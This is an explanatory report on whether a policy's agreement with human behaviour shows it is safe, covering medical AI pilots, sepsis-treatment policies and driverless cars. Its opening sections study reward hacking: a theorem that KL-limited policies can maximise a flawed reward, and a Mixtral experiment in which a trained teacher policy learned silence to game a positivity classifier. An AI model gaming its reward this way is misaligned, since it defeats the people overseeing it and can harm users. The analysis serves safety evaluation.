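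A careful predictor of human behaviour must assign some probability to actions it hasn't seen. Suppose a person has made 10,000 similar decisions without ever taking a certain action. A standard estimate of the chance that they take it next time is about one in 10,000, so a policy that is certain to take it has a KL divergence of only 9.2 nats from the predictor for that decision. After a million such decisions, the divergence is still only 13.8 nats. In an unfamiliar situation, the earlier decisions are weaker evidence, so the divergence can be smaller.

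Cohen and colleagues prove a more general result for an idealised predictor that considers every pattern of behaviour a computer program could produce and gives simpler patterns more weight. In outline:

1. Take any pattern that fits the person's record so far.
2. Construct a second pattern that is identical until some new kind of event happens, and from then on does whatever earns the most reward.
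3. Both patterns fit the record equally well, because the event has never happened.
4. If the change takes Δ extra bits to describe, the second pattern has at least 2^−Δ times the weight of the first.
5. A policy that follows the second pattern after the event therefore has a KL divergence of at most Δ ln 2 nats.

If Δ is 20, the divergence is at most 13.9 nats, however long the run continues. More data helps only by reducing the number of simple events that have never happened, and Cohen and colleagues prove that this number falls extremely slowly. The result is dangerous only if maximising the flawed reward would be catastrophic and the policy is capable enough to find out how to maximise it.

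In the experiment, the language model Mixtral played a student, and a second policy was trained to play the teacher. An automatic classifier scored how positive the student's replies were, and the teacher earned more reward for more positive replies. Mixtral was also the reference policy, and the teacher had a fixed KL budget of 10 or 20 nats for a conversation of 256 tokens (words or parts of words).

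With a budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing too, and the classifier gave each empty reply a neutral score of 0.5. The policy used much of its budget in the first few replies, after which staying silent used little more because Mixtral predicted more silence. With 10 nats, the teacher moved towards the same behaviour with moderate success. Another language model judged Mixtral's original teacher better than the 10-nat policy in 84.7% of comparisons and better than the 20-nat policy in 88.7%.

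Ten nats is enough to make a one-in-22,000 event certain. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real teachers would keep responding with silence, so they infer that the policy was further from people than from the model of people. That is plausible, but they did not measure how often real teachers do this. The harm was also mild, and Mixtral is far less capable than current models, so the experiment supports the proposed mechanism better than it supports the prediction of catastrophe. The theorem concerns an ideal predictor. Real networks may assign less probability to unseen behaviour, though nobody can rely on that for safety.

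Cohen and colleagues suggest using the cautious imitator described earlier as the reference. If the true demonstrator is among the imitator's leading models, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the demonstrator does, so a policy that stays close to the imitator is at least as close to the demonstrator. They left open how to build a practical version for large models. Even a perfect reference would not change the earlier calculation, since a policy could still make certain an event that people cause once in a million runs while diverging from the reference by only 13.8 nats.

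Replacing KL divergence with total variation would make matters worse. Cohen and colleagues prove that with a fixed limit on total variation, the only actions that become more likely are those that maximise the flawed reward, even if the reference policy copies the person perfectly. The earlier total-variation bound still holds, but training can push a policy to take all the extra risk the bound allows.

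### Is a match still evidence after training for it?

Training a policy to match people can make it safer while making the match weaker evidence that it is safe. Suppose half of all candidate policies are safe. Without training to match people, 80% of the safe policies and 10% of the unsafe ones reach a certain agreement score, so a policy that reaches it has an 89% chance of being safe. If training raises 99% of both the safe and the unsafe policies to that score, a policy that reaches it still has only a 50% chance of being safe. The training may also have made some unsafe policies safe, but we can't tell how many from the score.

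This is an example of Goodhart's law, which Kwa and colleagues quote as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". The driving planner PDM-Hybrid is a clear case, because a learned correction doubled its agreement with human paths without changing how the car drove.

A policy's agreement with human behaviour is stronger evidence of safety if the policy wasn't trained to agree. Suppose developers train a driving policy in a simulator, rewarding it only for arriving without a crash, and it learns to brake where people brake. It is probably responding to the same hazards as human drivers. A policy trained to imitate drivers might match them just as often by responding to the brake light on its own dashboard.

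Matching human behaviour is evidence that a policy is safe only if the match occurs in situations where the right action isn't obvious, since almost any competent policy drives straight on an empty road. The policy also has to be independent of the people it matches. A language model tuned on human ratings isn't independent, even if its developers never trained it on the decisions used in the test. An independent policy can still make the same mistakes as people if its sensors miss the same things people miss.

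Choosing among policies can also weaken the evidence, even if none of them was trained to match people. Prinster and colleagues warn of this bias when developers estimate the risk of many policies and deploy the most ambitious one that looks safe. Suppose developers test 20 policies in 100 runs each, and every policy has a 1% chance of causing harm in any run. Each policy has a 37% chance of causing no harm in its test, so at least one of the 20 will almost certainly have a perfect record. If the developers pick that policy, its real risk is still 1%. Similarly, if they keep whichever of many policies agrees best with people, part of its score is luck, and they need new recordings to find out how much.

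## What should be measured besides agreement before a policy is trusted?

An agreement score doesn't measure how much harm a policy's mistakes would do, or how people would fare if it acted. No single test settles both questions, but developers can run several, exposing people to the policy only after safer tests have found no serious fault.

| Check | What it adds to agreement | Main cost | What it can miss |
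|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement by severity and rarity | Separates dangerous mismatches from harmless ones | Someone has to grade the decisions | Mistakes that people make too |
| Blind expert review | Judges which action was better | Specialists' time | Habits that the experts share |
| Hazard scenarios | Tests rare dangers on purpose | Experts have to define each hazard | Hazards that nobody listed |
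| Closed-loop simulation | Follows the results of the policy's own actions | Building a realistic simulator | Faults in whatever the simulator gets wrong |
| Silent running | Uses current cases and live data | Months of waiting for rare cases | Effects of acting on the advice |
| Supervised use in stages | Lets a person stop errors in real use | Reviewers' time and some risk | Rare harms, and errors that reviewers accept |
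| Randomised trial | Measures the effect on outcomes without confounding | Often thousands of participants | Rare harms and later versions |
| Outcome monitoring | Counts harm in ordinary use | People are already exposed | Harm that nobody reports |

### Grading the disagreements

A tester can sort the recorded decisions by how much harm a wrong choice could do, then report agreement for each group. In the earlier example, this would expose the policy that missed 40 of the 50 emergencies among 10,000 decisions. The size of each group also matters, because a policy that handles all five recorded cases of some danger correctly could still fail in up to 45% of such cases, at 95% confidence.

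A pilot in Utah shows why agreement should be measured separately for each kind of decision. An AI from Doctronic assesses whether patients can renew their existing prescriptions. According to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, it recommended renewal in 72% of cases and referred the rest to a physician. Reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of the renewals but only 69% of the referrals, and considered the other referrals overly cautious. In the combined agreement rate of about 85%, an unnecessary referral, which takes up a physician's time, counts the same as an unsafe renewal, which could injure a patient.

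Doctronic co-founder Adam Oskowitz says in Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals. Doing so would probably raise the agreement rate even if a few of the extra renewals were dangerous.

Doctronic also graded its disagreements with physicians by medical risk. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reports that none was worse than "minor-to-moderate risk". These grades are more useful than a match rate, but the company assigned them itself. An independent panel that doesn't know which choice was the machine's, like the one at the Bangkok cancer hospital, has less opportunity to favour either side.

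### Four hazards in sepsis treatment

Scenario tests check what a policy does when a known danger arises. Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) ran such tests on the AI Clinician, the sepsis system described earlier, in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*. Several of the system's developers took part. The team used expert opinion and published research to define four hazards: too little fluid, too much fluid, too little vasopressor and too much vasopressor. They then looked for situations in the Boston records where each hazard could arise. Blood pressure here is the average over a heartbeat, in millimetres of mercury. Central venous pressure, measured near the heart, is a rough guide to whether a patient needs fluid.

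| Situation | Unsafe decision | Times the situation arose | Clinicians' unsafe rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blood pressure below 55 | No vasopressor and little or no fluid | 29,089 | 54% |
| Blood pressure above 95 | Maximum vasopressor dose | 118,869 | 2.5% |
| Blood pressure of 55 or less and low central venous pressure | No fluid | 661 | 54% |
| Blood pressure of 75 or more, over 10 litres of accumulated fluid and high central venous pressure | Maximum fluid dose | 9,409 | 37% |

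The third situation arose in fewer than one in a thousand of the 984,269 recorded decisions, so a policy could get it wrong every time and its overall agreement would barely change.

Clinicians made 21,489 unsafe decisions, and the original AI Clinician would have made 20,079. The policy had a lower unsafe rate for three of the hazards, and the difference for the third row of the table was not statistically significant. Festor and colleagues then retrained the policy with a 30-point penalty for each unsafe decision. Its unsafe decisions fell to 18,929, 12% fewer than the clinicians made.

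That is a modest improvement for dangers that the researchers had explicitly described. The algorithm may still choose a penalized decision if the estimated benefit is large enough. A rule blocking these doses in these situations would have reduced the count to zero, but it would also have blocked any justified exceptions.

The clinicians' high rates suggest such exceptions existed. Doctors left low blood pressure untreated more often in patients who were otherwise relatively well, perhaps deliberately. Some patients with bleeding around the brain need unusually high blood pressure, and the records probably still included some dying patients whose doctors had stopped active treatment. The policy's lower rate therefore doesn't prove that its decisions were better. The test also leaves out many hazards, such as giving extra fluid to patients with heart failure.

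### Simulated patients who left intensive care too soon

Tests of single decisions don't show what happens after each decision. In driving, closed-loop simulation has exposed many failures that tests on recorded situations missed. Medical simulators are harder to trust because researchers often have to build them from the same records used to train the policy.

Ji, Oberst and colleagues (2020), in *Trajectory Inspection*, found a way to use clinicians' knowledge to check both the policy and the simulator. They rebuilt the AI Clinician from its published code, using 20,090 intensive-care admissions, and did the following:

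1. They picked cases in which the policy advised unusually aggressive treatment, or in which the model predicted a much better outcome than the patient actually had.
2. They simulated how each patient's stay would continue under the policy.
3. They compared the simulated stays with the patient's real treatment and medical notes.
4. When something looked wrong, they checked whether it was common in the whole dataset.

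One patient was recovering well from heart surgery, and her doctors had greatly reduced or stopped her fluids and vasopressors. The policy advised large doses of both, which would probably have raised her risk of fluid on the lungs. In the records, only six patients in her condition had received the advised combination, and all six survived. Of the 161 who received the most common treatment, 148 survived, or 92%. If both treatments were equally good, there would still be about a 60% chance that all six survived. The algorithm did not account for how few patients had received the combination it advised.

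Another patient had advanced lung cancer and died. In all five simulated stays he was alive 90 days later, although changing his fluids and vasopressors could not have treated the cancer.

The simulated patients also left intensive care implausibly early. The records covered at most 20 four-hour periods, and the original researchers had attached each patient's eventual survival or death to the last period. The model therefore treated the end of the recording as the end of the stay, even if the patient was still critically ill. In 52.8% of the simulated stays that ended in discharge and survival, the patient was still on vasopressors at the end, compared with 4.9% in the training records. Doctors normally take patients off these drugs and monitor them before discharge.

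An agreement score would not have revealed any of these causes. But the inspection covered only two patients in detail, and Ji and colleagues chose them because something looked suspicious, so it can't show how often the policy gives bad advice. A simulated stay can also look reasonable to a doctor and still be wrong.

### Silent running

A silent deployment runs the policy on live data without showing its advice to the doctors, so their decisions remain independent of it. This tests whether the policy can handle late or missing measurements. Festor and colleagues left testing in the field for later work.

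The main drawback is the time needed to collect enough emergencies. If a ward makes 200 decisions a day and one of them is an emergency, collecting the 300 calculated earlier would take about ten months.

### The first hundred acne patients

In October 2026, Utah approved an AI that issues initial prescriptions, the first pilot of its kind according to Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*. The system, from Nolla Health, treats adults whose acne is not severe, and can choose only from a list of medicines applied to the skin. This limits the harm that a mistake could do. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes three stages:

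1. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves every prescription before the patient receives it.
2. In the second stage, which covers 500 patients, the AI issues prescriptions by itself and a physician reviews them daily afterwards.
3. In the third stage, physicians review a sample every week.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* gives somewhat different rules for this type of pilot. Two physicians independently approve each prescription in the first stage, reviews are weekly in the second, and monthly audits cover at least 10% of cases in the third. To leave the first stage, the AI must agree with physicians at least 95% of the time and miss no "hard stops". These are conditions, such as pregnancy, that require it to block the prescription or refer the patient.

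The hard-stop rule is an important addition because a single dangerous miss counts, however high the agreement rate is. But its value depends on how many patients with hard-stop conditions apply. If only five do, a perfect record is weak evidence that the policy is safe.

A run without serious errors is also limited evidence. The table shows how likely such a run is at different true error rates, assuming that cases are independent and reviewers recognise every serious error.

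| True rate of serious errors | Chance of none in 100 cases | Chance of none in 500 cases |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 37% | 0.7% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 90% | 61% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99% | 95% |

If a policy makes no serious errors in 100 test cases, a tester can be 95% confident that its serious error rate is below about 3%. With none in 500, the limit is about 0.6%, or one in 167. That rate may be acceptable for decisions about acne creams, but it would not be for decisions about a drug that can kill.

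Sampling weakens the check further. If 1,000 prescriptions include five serious errors, a random 10% sample has a 59% chance of containing none of them. The Utah rules partly compensate by requiring an immediate review of every reported adverse event. A severe event also pauses autonomous prescribing and brings back full physician review.

The evidence applies only to the version that physicians reviewed. Michelle Mello, a health-policy researcher quoted by TechTarget, warns that companies may be able to change an accepted system significantly without the same scrutiny.

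### When the reviewer has seen the answer

Physician approval during use differs from agreement with old records, which tests whether the policy would have made the same choices as doctors who worked without it. In the Utah pilots, a physician sees the AI's proposal and decides whether it is acceptable. The physician can therefore approve a harmless proposal that differs from what they would have chosen, and can stop a dangerous prescription before it reaches the patient.

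But seeing the proposal can influence the physician. In the sepsis experiment described earlier, doctors were more than three times as likely to choose exactly the recommended treatment if they had seen the recommendation. Reviewers may also depend on the AI for their facts. Doctronic's physicians judged renewals on the information the AI had gathered, so if it approved a renewal because it had failed to ask about a symptom, they might have approved it for the same reason.

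A second reviewer helps only if the review is well designed. According to Fierce Healthcare, at least one of two Doctronic physicians approved 97% of the recommended renewals. The second physician saw only the cases the first had not approved, so the second review could only raise the approval rate from 91%, much as in the Bengaluru study of Watson. Requiring both physicians to approve, as in the acne pilot, is stricter. If each independently misses 10% of dangerous proposals, both will miss only 1%, but if the same incomplete information misleads both, they may still miss 10%.

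Very high agreement targets can make it harder to detect whether the AI is influencing physicians' answers. The Utah Department of Commerce requires another company, Legion, to exceed 98% agreement in its first 250 cases and 99% in the next 1,000. Yet the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI* reports that Doctronic's reviewers agreed with the AI about as often as with each other. If two physicians agree on 91% of cases, an AI can match them at most 95.5% of the time on average unless it influences their answers. Legion's cases may be more clear-cut, but a score above 98% could also mean that physicians are deferring to the AI.

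Developers could measure this by asking physicians to decide a random share of cases before seeing the AI's proposal. They could also include some proposals they know are wrong, block them from reaching patients, and count how many the reviewers catch.

### What a randomised trial can detect

A randomised trial can test the claim about patient outcomes directly, because chance decides which patients' doctors receive the policy's advice. It measures the combined effect of the advice and the doctors' response to it. Good advice may do little if doctors ignore it, and a warning that seems harmless may hurt patients. Festor and colleagues cite a trial of an alert for acute kidney injury that found possible harm in some settings.

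The number of patients a trial needs depends on the size of the effect. If a policy cut the death rate from 40% to 35%, roughly the benefit the vasopressin study suggested, a trial would need about 2,900 patients for an 80% chance of detecting it. For the same chance of detecting an increase in a rare harm from one in 1,000 patients to two in 1,000, it would need about 47,000. A trial large enough to show that a policy saves lives on average can therefore miss a rare harm.

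### Counting crashes on the road

Driverless cars have now driven far enough that we can compare their outcomes with those of human drivers, without asking whether the car did what a person would have done. Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026, and compares its crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas.

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
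|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |

Waymo's cars were in about three crashes that killed or seriously injured someone, compared with about 58 expected at the human rate. Both figures include crashes regardless of who was at fault. The lower crash count is much stronger evidence of safety than any match with recorded driving.

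The comparison has limits. Waymo did the analysis itself, although it publishes the data, and earlier versions of the method have appeared in peer-reviewed papers such as *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025). The human rate for injury crashes is raised to account for an estimated 32% that never reach police records. Without that correction, the human rate would be about 2.56 and Waymo's advantage would shrink from 82% to 74%. The human figures also exclude freeways and are not adjusted for time of day, although crash rates are higher late at night.

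Outcome data also arrive only after the cars are on the road. Even with no serious crashes, a fleet would have to drive about 14 million miles to show with 95% confidence that it was safer than human drivers, who have 0.21 serious crashes per million miles. Waymo decides whether a car is "safe enough" before release, using a safety case, which is a structured argument supported by test results. It says it does not base that decision on its crash record.

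### A careful and competent driver

Waymo's figures for human drivers cover everyone who drives, including people who are drunk or looking at their phones. British law sets a higher standard. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires ministers to issue an official statement of safety principles for self-driving vehicles. According to the Department for Transport's *Public perceptions of the safety of automated vehicles*, the statement must ensure that authorised vehicles are at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", the benchmark the law already uses to judge people's driving.

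The government published its draft on 17 June 2026. CMS's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* counts ten proposed principles and gives 9 September as the end of the consultation. *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles* groups the behaviours behind them into five themes:

- vehicle control
- anticipating, perceiving and reacting to hazards
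- obeying traffic rules
- interacting with other road users
- adapting to road conditions

The draft principles are based on how good drivers behave, which is different from matching a recorded path. For example, a car that brakes earlier than the recorded driver may be anticipating hazards better. The statement will guide decisions on which vehicles to authorise, and Beyond the Vote (2026) reports that it will also guide annual evaluations of fleet performance. The full framework is due by late 2027.

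Crash records can't easily test this standard, because nobody knows how many miles careful and competent people drive. Waymo tests how well its software avoids collisions by comparing it with a similar benchmark, an unimpaired driver who is looking at the danger, but says it can't calculate a crash rate for such drivers for the same reason. On Waymo's own figures, they would need an injury-crash rate 82% below the human average to match its cars.
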